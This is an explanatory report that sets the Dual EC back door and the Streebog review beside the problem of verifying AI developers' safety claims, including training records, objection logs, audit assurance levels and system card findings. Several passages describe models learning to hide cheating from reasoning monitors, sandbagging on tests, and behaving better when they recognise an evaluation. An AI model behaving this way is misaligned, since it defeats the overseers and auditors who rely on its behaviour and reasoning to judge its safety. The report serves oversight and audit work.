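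A rule like this is much easier to apply before countries start using a design. In Tel Aviv, France's expert asked whether the Russians could replace the table. They answered that it would be very difficult, because the algorithms were already standards in Russia and other former Soviet countries and were used in a lot of hardware and software. Shishkin thought the table wasn't the best possible, and said the designers would have changed it if they had known about its properties.

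When the makers of an older design have lost their records, the committee has to either trust them or refuse the design. It will sometimes refuse honest people, which seems acceptable with seven other ciphers available. But the committee should say in advance that it will expect a procedure, because the Russians could fairly complain that nobody had told them.

### Claims about how a model was trained

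AI developers also make claims about how they trained a model. A company may say that it kept test questions out of the training data, or didn't train the model on a certain kind of signal. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for the evidence it thinks developers should assemble before they continue a major training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

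The guideline concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to catch than a model that doesn't. If a grader reads the reasoning and penalises mentions of cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

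A safety case that followed this guideline would have to include a statement about a particular model, such as "no grader saw the model's reasoning during this run". An outsider can't confirm that from the finished model. Perrin could test the Russian claim because mathematicians know exactly what random tables look like and the whole table fits on a page. A large model has billions of numbers or more, and nobody knows how they would differ if a grader had seen the reasoning. Tests can still provide warnings. If the model often cheats but never mentions this in its written reasoning, something may have taught it not to, though there could be other causes.

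The wording also matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the relevant heading as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" (the model's written reasoning), which is broader than keeping that reasoning from graders. Suppose staff use a monitor to read the reasoning and then delete every suspicious example before the next round of training. No grader has seen the reasoning, but the model learns only from examples whose reasoning looked innocent. A reviewer should find out which claim the developer is making before asking for evidence.

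These records would let a reviewer check the claim in either form:

| Record | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| Code and settings of every grader, with the date of each change | Whether any grader was able to receive the reasoning |
| Stored copies of what the graders received | Whether any grader did receive it |
| Rules and logs for filtering training examples | Whether staff or software selected examples by their reasoning |
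| List of the earlier models that the run started from or used for data and grading | Whether an earlier model learned under different rules and passed on its habits |
| Fingerprints of the saved versions of the model | Whether the released model is the one that came out of the recorded run |

The last row describes a use for a hash function like Streebog. The developer records a fingerprint each time it saves the model, and a reviewer later computes the fingerprint of the released version and compares it with the recorded ones.

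The OpenAI guidelines cover part of the table. According to The Indian Express, they recommend reviewing training data manually and with AI agents, and keeping transcripts of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can overwrite. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend), including its use to generate data or grade other models. This recommendation corresponds to the fourth row.

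Storage that nobody can overwrite protects a log from later changes, but it doesn't show that the log was complete to begin with. A reviewer can check completeness by comparing counts. If a run included 10 million graded attempts and the log records what graders received for only 9.6 million, the missing 400,000 need an explanation.

Reviewers can't read 10 million entries, so they have to sample. If one entry in 1,000 contains reasoning, a random sample of 3,000 will miss all of those entries about 5 per cent of the time. If only one in 2,000 does, perhaps because a single type of task had the wrong setting, the same sample will miss them all about 22 per cent of the time. It is therefore better to read the settings for every type of task first, then sample entries from each.

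An outside team may soon test a broader claim about training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced work with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo is to assess four claims, the first of which is "Training did not incentivize subversion", according to the plan as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For this stage, OpenAI promises access to selected models and saved versions, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and its researchers.

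That is far more than the ISO group got from the Russian designers. The list doesn't include the graders' code or stored copies of their inputs, although OpenAI says more generally that assessors can get source code where an evaluation needs it. Apollo would need both to judge what the training rewarded. It would also need to know who selects the saved versions, because a team that sees only some stages of a run can't rule out that a different grader was used at the others. Apollo has said that its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

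## Recording objections and acting on them

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to get the committee to act on it. ISO published Streebog before outsiders had worked out the structure in its table, but reviewers identified both main faults in Dual EC, a random number generator from the NSA, while NIST's standard was still a draft. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with both faults in it, and told people to stop using Dual EC only in 2013, after newspapers had reported on leaked NSA documents.

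### Two public points and a secret number

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody else can guess, for example to make keys. Physical randomness is scarce, so a generator takes a small random value and stretches it into a long stream. At any moment the generator holds a secret number, called its state, and anyone who learns it can compute the numbers that follow.

Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. If s is a whole number, sP means the point P added to itself s times. A computer can quickly work out sP from s and P, but nobody knows a practical way to get s back from P and sP. The standard supplies two public points, P and Q. From the state s, the generator computes:

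next state = x(sP)

output = x(sQ)

Here x stands for the first coordinate of a point. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. She sees an output, which is the first coordinate of sQ, and works out the second from the equation of the curve. Then she multiplies the point by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the next state, so a single output lets her predict all the later ones.

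The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 7 and d be 3, so that P is 21. If the state is 4, the output is 28 and the next state is 84. The person who chose the points can multiply 28 by 3 and get 84 without learning that the state was 4. Anyone could find d here by dividing 21 by 7, but on the curve nobody has a practical way to do that division, so only the person who chose the points knows d.

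Dual EC discards 16 of the 256 bits of each output. An attacker who knows d, the secret number relating the standard's two points, only has to try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe an experiment they ran with other researchers. The d for the official points isn't public, so the team replaced those points with its own in real encryption software. On a cluster of 16 processors, the team broke a connection secured by one version of BSAFE, a library from RSA Security, in under three seconds. Most of the other attacks took between one and three hours.

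An honest designer can prove that she doesn't know d, the number that connects Q to P. She publishes a phrase, runs it through a hash function and uses the result to pick Q. She can't control the hash function's output, so she can't choose a Q whose d she knows. Trying many phrases could rig a random substitution table, but it doesn't help her here, because the curve has about 2^256 points and she would have to hit one whose d she already knew. John Kelsey was one of the two NIST employees listed as the standard's authors. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, a talk from early 2015, he said that NIST's standards contained a method of this kind, but that nobody seemed ever to have used it.

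### What happened to each objection

Bernstein and colleagues reconstructed the history partly from emails and drafts that became public after 2013.

| Date | Objection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Kelsey asks where Q came from | Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replies that Q is in effect the public key for a random private key. He adds that the NSA ruled out generating Q openly and that he couldn't discuss the idea in public |
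| 2005 | The cryptographer Niels Ferguson tells ANSI's committee about the possible back door | The NSA says it generated the points in a secure, classified way, and NIST adds an appendix on generating others |
| March 2006 | Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian academic, sends NIST a paper showing that the output is biased, so that some patterns appear too often | NIST leaves the generator as it is |
| May 2006 | Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in the Netherlands, improve Gjøsteen's attack and call Dual EC insecure | NIST publishes the standard the next month, with the full bias |
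| August 2007 | Ferguson and Dan Shumow, both at Microsoft, describe the back door at a large conference | NIST keeps Dual EC in the standard |

The appendix explained how users could generate their own points, which seemed to answer Ferguson, but it also advised them not to, in case they picked weak ones. Another paragraph required the official points in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for encryption products, so a company that wanted to sell to the government couldn't use the safer option. That rule was already in ANSI's draft of June 2004, and nobody changed it when the option to generate points was added. A reviewer who checked every mention of P and Q, like the one who traced "full load" through the charger standard, would have found the conflict.

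The editors missed a chance to fix both the bias and the back door. Gjøsteen thought the bias had only a modest practical effect, so the editors may have felt safe in ignoring it. Kelsey acknowledges that the bias arose because the generator discarded too few bits. That also made the back door easy to use. Each extra discarded bit doubles the attacker's work. If the generator had discarded 80 bits instead of 16, the search that took under three seconds would have taken the same cluster more than a trillion years.

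Lateness doesn't explain why the objection failed. NIST's deadline for comments was 1 February 2006, but its staff acted on a comment that arrived two days late and one from Johnson that arrived on 31 March. They were still editing the text in May.

In 2007 the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the "secret numbers" for the back door. NIST would have had no such evidence whether or not the NSA knew d, so the lack of evidence was no reason to believe that the generator was safe. Only the designers could have settled the question, by replacing Q.

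NIST had also made the back door easier to use a few months earlier. The 2006 version let software mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request for numbers. This often blocked the attack because it changed the s from which the generator computed the next state. A revision in March 2007 added an update at the end of each request, before any new input went in. Somebody who knew d could then recover the updated state and only had to guess the extra input. NIST said the update was meant to protect the latest random number if someone later stole the state. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a simpler and faster change would have protected it fully.

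The objection that succeeded at ISO came with a replacement text. In 2003, ISO's security subcommittee had a draft without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It argued that the text lacked depth and attached a 153-page replacement, based on ANSI's draft, that included Dual EC and its two points. ISO published a standard with Dual EC in 2005. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a takeover, though unpaid experts may simply have welcomed a finished text. The academics who objected to the bias could offer only a proof that something was wrong, and nobody on the editing committee worked on a fix.

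Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave the agency's side in a 2014 talk. He said he had told the people writing the standard that nobody else would use such an ugly and slow generator, and that others could put in any points they liked. The certification rule did not allow other points, although the appendix did. But dozens of commercial libraries offered Dual EC, and BSAFE used it by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default. The case for a deliberate back door is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published d.

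### What NIST concluded about its own process

Kelsey's talk gives four causes. NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The group that edited the standard was insular and ignored or played down outside comments. Dual EC had a champion on ANSI's editing committee, who wanted existing products to comply with the standard. NIST's records and project management were poor.

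The evidence supports him on the first cause. In a draft of the text about Dual EC's security, Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from colleagues or from "one of the NSA guys". He was right to ask, but the advice came from the NSA, which had submitted the generator. The NSA had also supplied another of the standard's four generators, and NIST changed that one extensively, so NIST's staff could clearly revise the NSA's work when they understood it.

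Kelsey was a co-author, so he had reason to blame the process rather than the people. But his account is candid, and on the main points it matches that of Bernstein and colleagues, who are among NIST's sharper critics.

NIST's advisory committee reviewed the affair in 2014 with a panel of outside experts. It recommended that NIST involve academic and industrial cryptographers more, hire more technical staff and work openly with cryptographers on specific problems. It accepted that NIST might still ask the NSA for advice, but said that NIST must be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. NIST also planned new rules of its own:

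- It would list every co-author. In the Dual EC standard, the NSA's co-authors had appeared only in the acknowledgements.
- It would identify anything the NSA contributed, and require public review and analysis before it considered an NSA algorithm.
- It would publish the comments it received and answer each one in public. Until then, authors had handled comments as they liked.
- It would accept comments at any time, since people often find errors when no consultation is open.
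- It would start each project with a statement of requirements and keep the drafts, notes and internal analyses. Staff who investigated Dual EC had trouble finding old ones.

It hadn't yet worked out how to record remarks made in conversation or comments covered by a confidentiality agreement.

Kelsey said of the changes that "mostly they're not enough". He had more confidence in a change of culture, a different relationship with the NSA, more cryptographers of NIST's own, and a recognition that well-funded attackers target standards. The history supports him. A rule that NIST must answer every comment in public would have forced it to reply to Gjøsteen, but NIST did reply to Schneier in writing, and its reply was bad. Someone independent has to be able to reject an answer. NIST could easily have left Dual EC out, because the standard had three other generators.

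### An objection about how much risk to take

The Dual EC objections concerned faults that other experts could confirm. Bernstein's present dispute with the IETF is harder to settle because it is partly about how much extra protection is worth having. The dispute is about using post-quantum methods alone, such as ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Many systems instead combine ML-KEM with an older method in a hybrid. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries web traffic, explains how this works on links between office networks. The older exchange runs first, its key encrypts the ML-KEM exchange, and the software mixes the results of both into the final keys, so an attacker has to break both methods.

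The case for the hybrid is that ML-KEM is fairly new, and the older method still protects users if somebody finds a flaw in ML-KEM's mathematics or software. The case for ML-KEM alone is that one method is simpler to build and check, and that the older one will add little once quantum computers can break it. Delay also puts users at risk, because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later.

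In the list of posts on his blog page *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026), Bernstein accuses the IETF of censoring dissent and dodging the issues. In one post he asks whether an attacker can "simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography". These are one party's accusations, and the comparison with Dual EC is technically weak because nobody has shown a back door in ML-KEM. The NSA doesn't oppose hybrids outright. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the agency refers organisations to hybrid methods that the IETF has published. Its algorithm suite for national security systems requires the strongest version of ML-KEM.

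New evidence from December 2026 was consistent with both views. Anthropic disclosed mathematical results that raise theoretical questions about the family of methods behind ML-KEM. An independent panel of cryptographers found that the attack fell far short of breaking NIST's standards, and advised organisations to choose the highest security levels and keep moving to the new methods. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*, an issue of the thezvi blog, that the US government and eight large technology companies were also urging a rapid move, though he was waiting for a clearer picture.

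The dispute does test the handling of objections. Under rough consensus, an IETF group may go ahead over an objection that it has considered and rejected, so the question is whether the chairs and the group really considered it. Anyone can compare Bernstein's accusations with the public mailing list, whereas outsiders saw Johnson's 2004 email only ten years later. But a reader would have to go through a great many messages to find out which objections were answered. A list with one entry for each objection would make that quick to check, though it might not settle who was right.

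### What AI companies do with outside findings

ISO's rules require a committee to respond to comments, but outsiders who find a fault in an AI model often don't know where to report it. According to the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, they tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post on social media so that nobody else announces it first. Rewards encourage people to report ordinary software faults, and the speaker says that Google alone paid out $12 million for such reports in a year, but reports of most AI flaws earn nothing. A 2025 paper of the same title proposes standard forms for reporting AI flaws and agreed rules for the people who look for them.

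Professional evaluators can usually reach the developer, but it isn't clear how often developers act on the evaluators' findings. The fullest attempt to count is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models.

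The researchers classed 211 findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard that was credible by the standards of developers' published safety frameworks. This test is sensible because companies can't easily dismiss a danger that their policies name.

Of 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86.0 per cent) had no adequate public response from the company. An adequate response had to be a specific mitigation in proportion to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and say explicitly which finding it addressed. The invented cases below illustrate this definition.

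| What the company does after a significant finding | Adequate response? |
|---|---|
| Adds a filter and credits the evaluator's report in the system card | Yes, if the filter is in proportion to the risk |
| Adds the same filter and says nothing | No |
| Announces "stronger safeguards" without mentioning the finding | No |
| Publishes a detailed argument that the evaluator made a mistake | No, because nothing has changed |
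| Credits the report and changes the wording of a warning | No, if the risk calls for more |

NIST's appendix on generating new points was a specific, public change, but it would probably not have counted as a proportionate response, because it left the back door in place for products that needed certification.

A missing public record doesn't prove that nobody did anything, so under this definition 86 per cent isn't the share of dangers that companies ignored. Patricia Paskov, who sets standards at an institute for AI evaluation, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before release. A company may fix a problem during that cycle and never mention it. It may also have good reason to reject a finding. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the latest reports in the sample.

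If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, 77 of the 179 significant findings, or 43 per cent, would remain unfixed. To bring that figure below 10 per cent, they would have had to fix at least 137 of the 154 without public credit. That is possible, but companies usually benefit from announcing a repair.

Other errors could mean the true picture is worse than the study suggests. The study relies on what companies say they changed, and an announced filter may not work. It also covers only published findings, so the 1,120 exclude any that a contract kept private. Companies largely control what becomes public, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classes evaluators under contract to the developer as second parties.

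The study therefore shows that outsiders usually can't find out how a developer responded to a serious finding. For example, a bank that reads an alarming evaluation of a model it uses can't tell whether the company fixed the problem, disputed the finding or forgot about it.

The Belfer Center's researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but a company could keep that promise without responding to the evaluator's findings.

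### Keeping an objection open until somebody settles it

A committee could prevent much of this with a public log. The table shows how NIST might have recorded the objection to the bias. Apart from the objection, the entries are invented.

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen: the output is biased, which breaks the draft's own requirements |
| Owner | A cryptographer who neither designed Dual EC nor argued for it |
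| Written answer | "Accepted: discard more bits" or "Rejected", with a calculation that Gjøsteen can check |
| Deadline | Two weeks before publication. If there is no answer by then, Dual EC comes out of the draft |
| Retest | Somebody outside the editing group measures the bias again and checks what else the change affects |
| Disagreement | If Gjøsteen still objects, NIST publishes his statement and its reply with the standard |

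The log has to include comments that arrive late, by email or in conversation, because Gjøsteen's paper and Kelsey's question about Q both came outside the formal consultation. If an objector needs confidentiality, the entry can describe the objection without naming them.

An objection's owner has to get it answered but needn't write the answer herself. She shouldn't be the submitter or the submitter's champion, since either could close the entry with an assurance like the one about points generated "in a secure, classified way". If she can't judge the answer, she has to find someone who can, and the log should name that person.

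The deadline matters most because it determines what happens if nobody acts. In 2006, Dual EC stayed in the standard by default. Under the rule in the table, its supporters would have had to answer Gjøsteen's objection, or Dual EC would have been removed. An unanswered objection should lead to removal only when the disputed part is easy to remove. If an objection affects something the standard can't do without, the better rule is to delay the vote for a fixed period, so that one person can't block the work forever.

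The retest should cover more than the original complaint. NIST's 2007 revision added protection against theft of the state but restored the back door in cases where extra input had blocked it. A tester who checked only that protection would have approved the change.

Logging every comment this way would exhaust a volunteer committee. The 2003 ISO draft received more than 150, most of them minor corrections. The full procedure should apply only to objections that, if true, would mean the text breaks one of its own requirements or misleads its users. Someone other than the submitter should decide which objections qualify. An objector who has had a reasoned answer should need new evidence to reopen the entry, or the group could spend years answering one persistent member.

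An AI developer both submits the safety claims and decides whether to release the model, so an outside body should keep the log. The developer could be barred from relying on a safeguard in its safety claims while a serious finding against that safeguard is past its deadline. Dropping a model over every unanswered finding would be too drastic. Deadlines would have to be in weeks because models change often. Some findings, such as a way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, would be dangerous to publish in full, but the log could still show the date, the severity and whether anyone had retested the repair.

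For disagreements to be public, evaluators also need to be able to publish. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI provide for two published reports and don't allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI could print its response beside each finding, with the date of any fix and the name of whoever retested it. Readers could then see where Apollo and OpenAI still disagree, and whether they disagree about a testable fact or about how much risk is acceptable.

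## Judging an AI developer's safety claim from outside

A log of objections helps only with claims that somebody has already challenged. An insurer who reads in a new system card that a risk is "low" has to decide for herself how much to trust that rating. She can't run the tests, but she can work out which parts of the claim have outside evidence and which depend on the company's word.

### Six steps for a reader with only the documents

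1. State the claim so that it could be false.
2. Break it into parts.
3. List the evidence for each part.
4. Ask who produced that evidence.
5. Work out what access an outsider would need to test it.
6. Grade each part, and then the whole.

Nobody can test "our model is safe", because no result would contradict it. A testable claim names the model, the harm, the people who might cause it and a limit on how much the model helps them. A developer might say that people without biology training get no further in planning a biological weapon with its filtered model than with a search engine. An outsider could give each tool to a separate group and compare their plans, which could show that the claim is false.

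The claim also has to name the exact version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released in two forms with different safeguards. A claim about how much the model helps with biology could be true of one form and false of the other.

For the second step, the insurer can sometimes use the developer's own breakdown of its case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) splits the company's case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all its behaviour. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

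If the seventh claim is false, a catastrophe could still happen by a route nobody thought of, even if the other seven are true. The fifth claim, that Anthropic would probably stop some kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe, matters most if the earlier claims are false.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments. Two conclude with "unlikely" and two with "somewhat unlikely", and together they are meant to justify "very unlikely". Whether they do depends on how independent they are, as with the endorsements of the battery test. Suppose the insurer starts with even odds of hidden misalignment and each independent argument divides those odds by 3. Four independent arguments reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 per cent. If all four depend on the same doubtful assumption and so count as one, the odds are 1 to 3, or 25 per cent.

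Two of the four arguments probably share an assumption. One relies on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and the other on its tests of the current ones, and both would be weaker if models behave unusually well when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation and says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The insurer then writes the evidence beside each part and leaves a blank where she finds none. For each piece, she asks who designed the test, who ran it, who supplied the material and who could change the wording of the result. A company can call a test "external" even if an outsider filled only one of those roles.

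Grading comes last. If the conclusion needs every part to hold, it can't deserve a better grade than the weakest of them.

### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | What an outsider can find out | What she still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | That it can do something, by getting it to do it | That it can't, since a better prompt or more time might succeed |
| Versions without safeguards | Whether inability or a filter stops the public version from doing harm | How well the filter resists a determined attacker |
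| Model internals | Signs that the model is holding back, and what it can do after further training | What most of its billions of numbers mean |
| Training records | Which data and rewards shaped the model | What the model learned from them |
| Governance records | Who approved the release, and whether they followed the company's rules | Whether the rules are any good |
| Staff interviews | How people work in practice, and which records matter | Anything staff don't know or won't say |

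The first two kinds work best together. Suppose a model completes 2 out of 100 dangerous tasks with its filters on. If a version without filters completes 3, the model is bad at these tasks, and someone who gets around the filters gains little. If the unfiltered version completes 60, the safety claim depends almost entirely on the filters, and the reader needs evidence about them. An evaluator who can test only the public version sees 2 out of 100 in both cases.

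Access to internals includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use internals to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also want auditors to develop a statistical signature of the model they examined and compare it with the model the public uses. That would help show whether the two models are the same, which a system card can't do.

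Training records are useful only if they are complete, and a company could leave out a whole training run. Auditors could look for gaps by checking whether the records account for all of the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the records account for 92, the other 8 might be idle time, bad bookkeeping or an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues say that this check is technically hard to do well, and that auditors who make only a light check will have to trust the company's figures.

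Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Privacy law protects some of the data, export rules may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company takeovers, where buyers examine confidential files in sealed-off "clean rooms", and from on-site inspections. They add that the company shouldn't be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested technology that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that no customers use.

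If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. The insurer can apply a milder version of this rule from outside the company. If an obvious test would settle a question and the developer neither reports it nor explains its absence, she should grade that part of the claim as untested, however confidently it is worded.

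### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to tell readers how much of an audit's conclusion the auditors had checked themselves.

| Level | Time | Scope | What auditors take on trust | Could they rule out deception by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system and the decisions about it | Most of what the company tells them, including how it trained the model | No |
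| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months at least | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | That the samples they check are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | No, but they could catch carelessness and cherry-picked results |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Everything the company does | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Mostly, except for elaborate schemes such as collusion or tampered hardware |
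| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections of buildings and staff | Very little | Yes, apart from tricks that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The report would be accurate even if three weeks was far too short to find any. At AAL-2, they might report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Outsiders would learn much more about the company from that report.

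In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would become possible by the middle of the year with some investment. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible, and the earliest dates they gave for them, in 2027, assumed that large investments would start soon. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, all with very high uncertainty. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

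In their view, one of the first AAL-1 audits was a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025), the AI evaluation organisation that did the review, found that Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and fairly completely, and that its redactions from the public version were justified on balance. Anthropic revised its report several times during the process, and METR revised its review, so an outsider who compares only the final versions will underestimate how much the reviewers contributed.

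*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Few earlier assessments had covered more than the models that companies sell.

The levels measure how sure the auditors are of their findings, so a company could receive an AAL-3 report that its safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues say this plainly, but a customer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement may well think it means the safeguards are good. A company should have to publish the auditors' finding whenever it publishes the level.

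AAL-1 arguably shouldn't count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that it wouldn't under the standards of some other fields, and include it because it is better than self-assessment alone. That is fair, but a developer could then advertise an "independent audit" after a few weeks of testing in which the auditors took nearly everything it told them on trust.

A bigger problem is that neither recommended level can detect lying, so the scheme currently gives little help to anyone who suspects a leading developer of deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues advise higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, as the leading developers do because they are racing each other. But they recommend AAL-2 for these companies because nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 audit.

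An honest company could give its auditors full access and still be wrong about its model, because researchers don't know how to test for some kinds of misalignment. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques could remain even after an AAL-3 audit. A high assurance level would mean that the auditors had seen everything the company knows, but the company may not know enough to tell whether its model is safe.

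### Three findings about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model begins with a summary that includes findings on research speed, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment.

If AI made AI research much faster, new dangers could appear before anyone had built safeguards against them. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its research staff and that its own measures show no "sustained AI-attributable" doubling in the speed of its work. It adds that external testing produced findings consistent with this.

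The claim includes a number, which is good, but it is about what Anthropic's measures show, so it could be true because the measures are poor. The words "sustained" and "AI-attributable" also leave room for judgement. Suppose a company makes twice as much progress as the year before, but has also hired more researchers and bought more chips. Whether it has crossed the threshold depends on how much of the increase someone decides to credit to AI.

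METR (2026) did the external testing under an unpaid agreement. It could query Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest in AI research and a set of problems in conceptual reasoning. METR asked whether the model would now dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It called its evaluation preliminary and didn't try to check whether Anthropic had kept to any particular threshold. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

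METR's work therefore gives stronger support to the statement that the model can't replace researchers than to the figure. The five tasks measure what a model can do on its own, but a company's pace also depends on how staff use the model and how long they wait for chips. If METR's results would have looked much the same at 1.8 times the old pace as at 2.2, a reader can't use them to determine which side of the line Anthropic is on. To test the figure, an outsider would need Anthropic's internal measures, records of staff and computing power, and interviews with researchers about how much time the model had saved them.

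Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and protects it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's reasoning on CB-2 for Opus 5.5 relies on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. A reader who wants to check this finding must therefore go back to the Mythos 5.1 finding and ask who tested that model. Such comparisons save time, and each one may be reasonable, but modest differences between successive models can add up to a large one, so somebody should occasionally rerun the full set of tests.

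Anthropic has also changed what CB-2 means. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make new weapons, and it is now whether the model can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Thezvi considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in its policy.

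The criticism is right about the comparison. A model that made a competent team twice as fast without replacing its best virologist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The narrower definition could still be better if a shortage of top experts is what prevents such weapons, and it may be easier to test. But a reader can't compare "not CB-2" in September with the same words from before the change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* also lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, so the same caution applies to the speed-up finding.

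In its summary, Anthropic attributes the weapons result to its own tests and mentions external testing only for research speed. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names Frontier Design as an outside evaluator alongside METR. A reader needs to know which claim Frontier Design tested before counting its work as support for any of them. To test the weapons claim, biologists from outside the company would need a version of the model without safeguards, enough time to learn how to get the best out of it, and Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses. Much of that list shouldn't be public, so a government institute is probably better suited to this work than a blog.

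Anthropic says the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low and refers readers to its August *Risk Report*. The report's argument is mainly about two other models, Mythos 5 and one Anthropic calls "Model 2", so readers have to ask which of its eight claims also apply to Opus 5.5 and what new evidence there is for each.

The main new evidence is Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic says it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and that the testing "still has limits". METR didn't assess alignment. The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review can't count as an independent endorsement.

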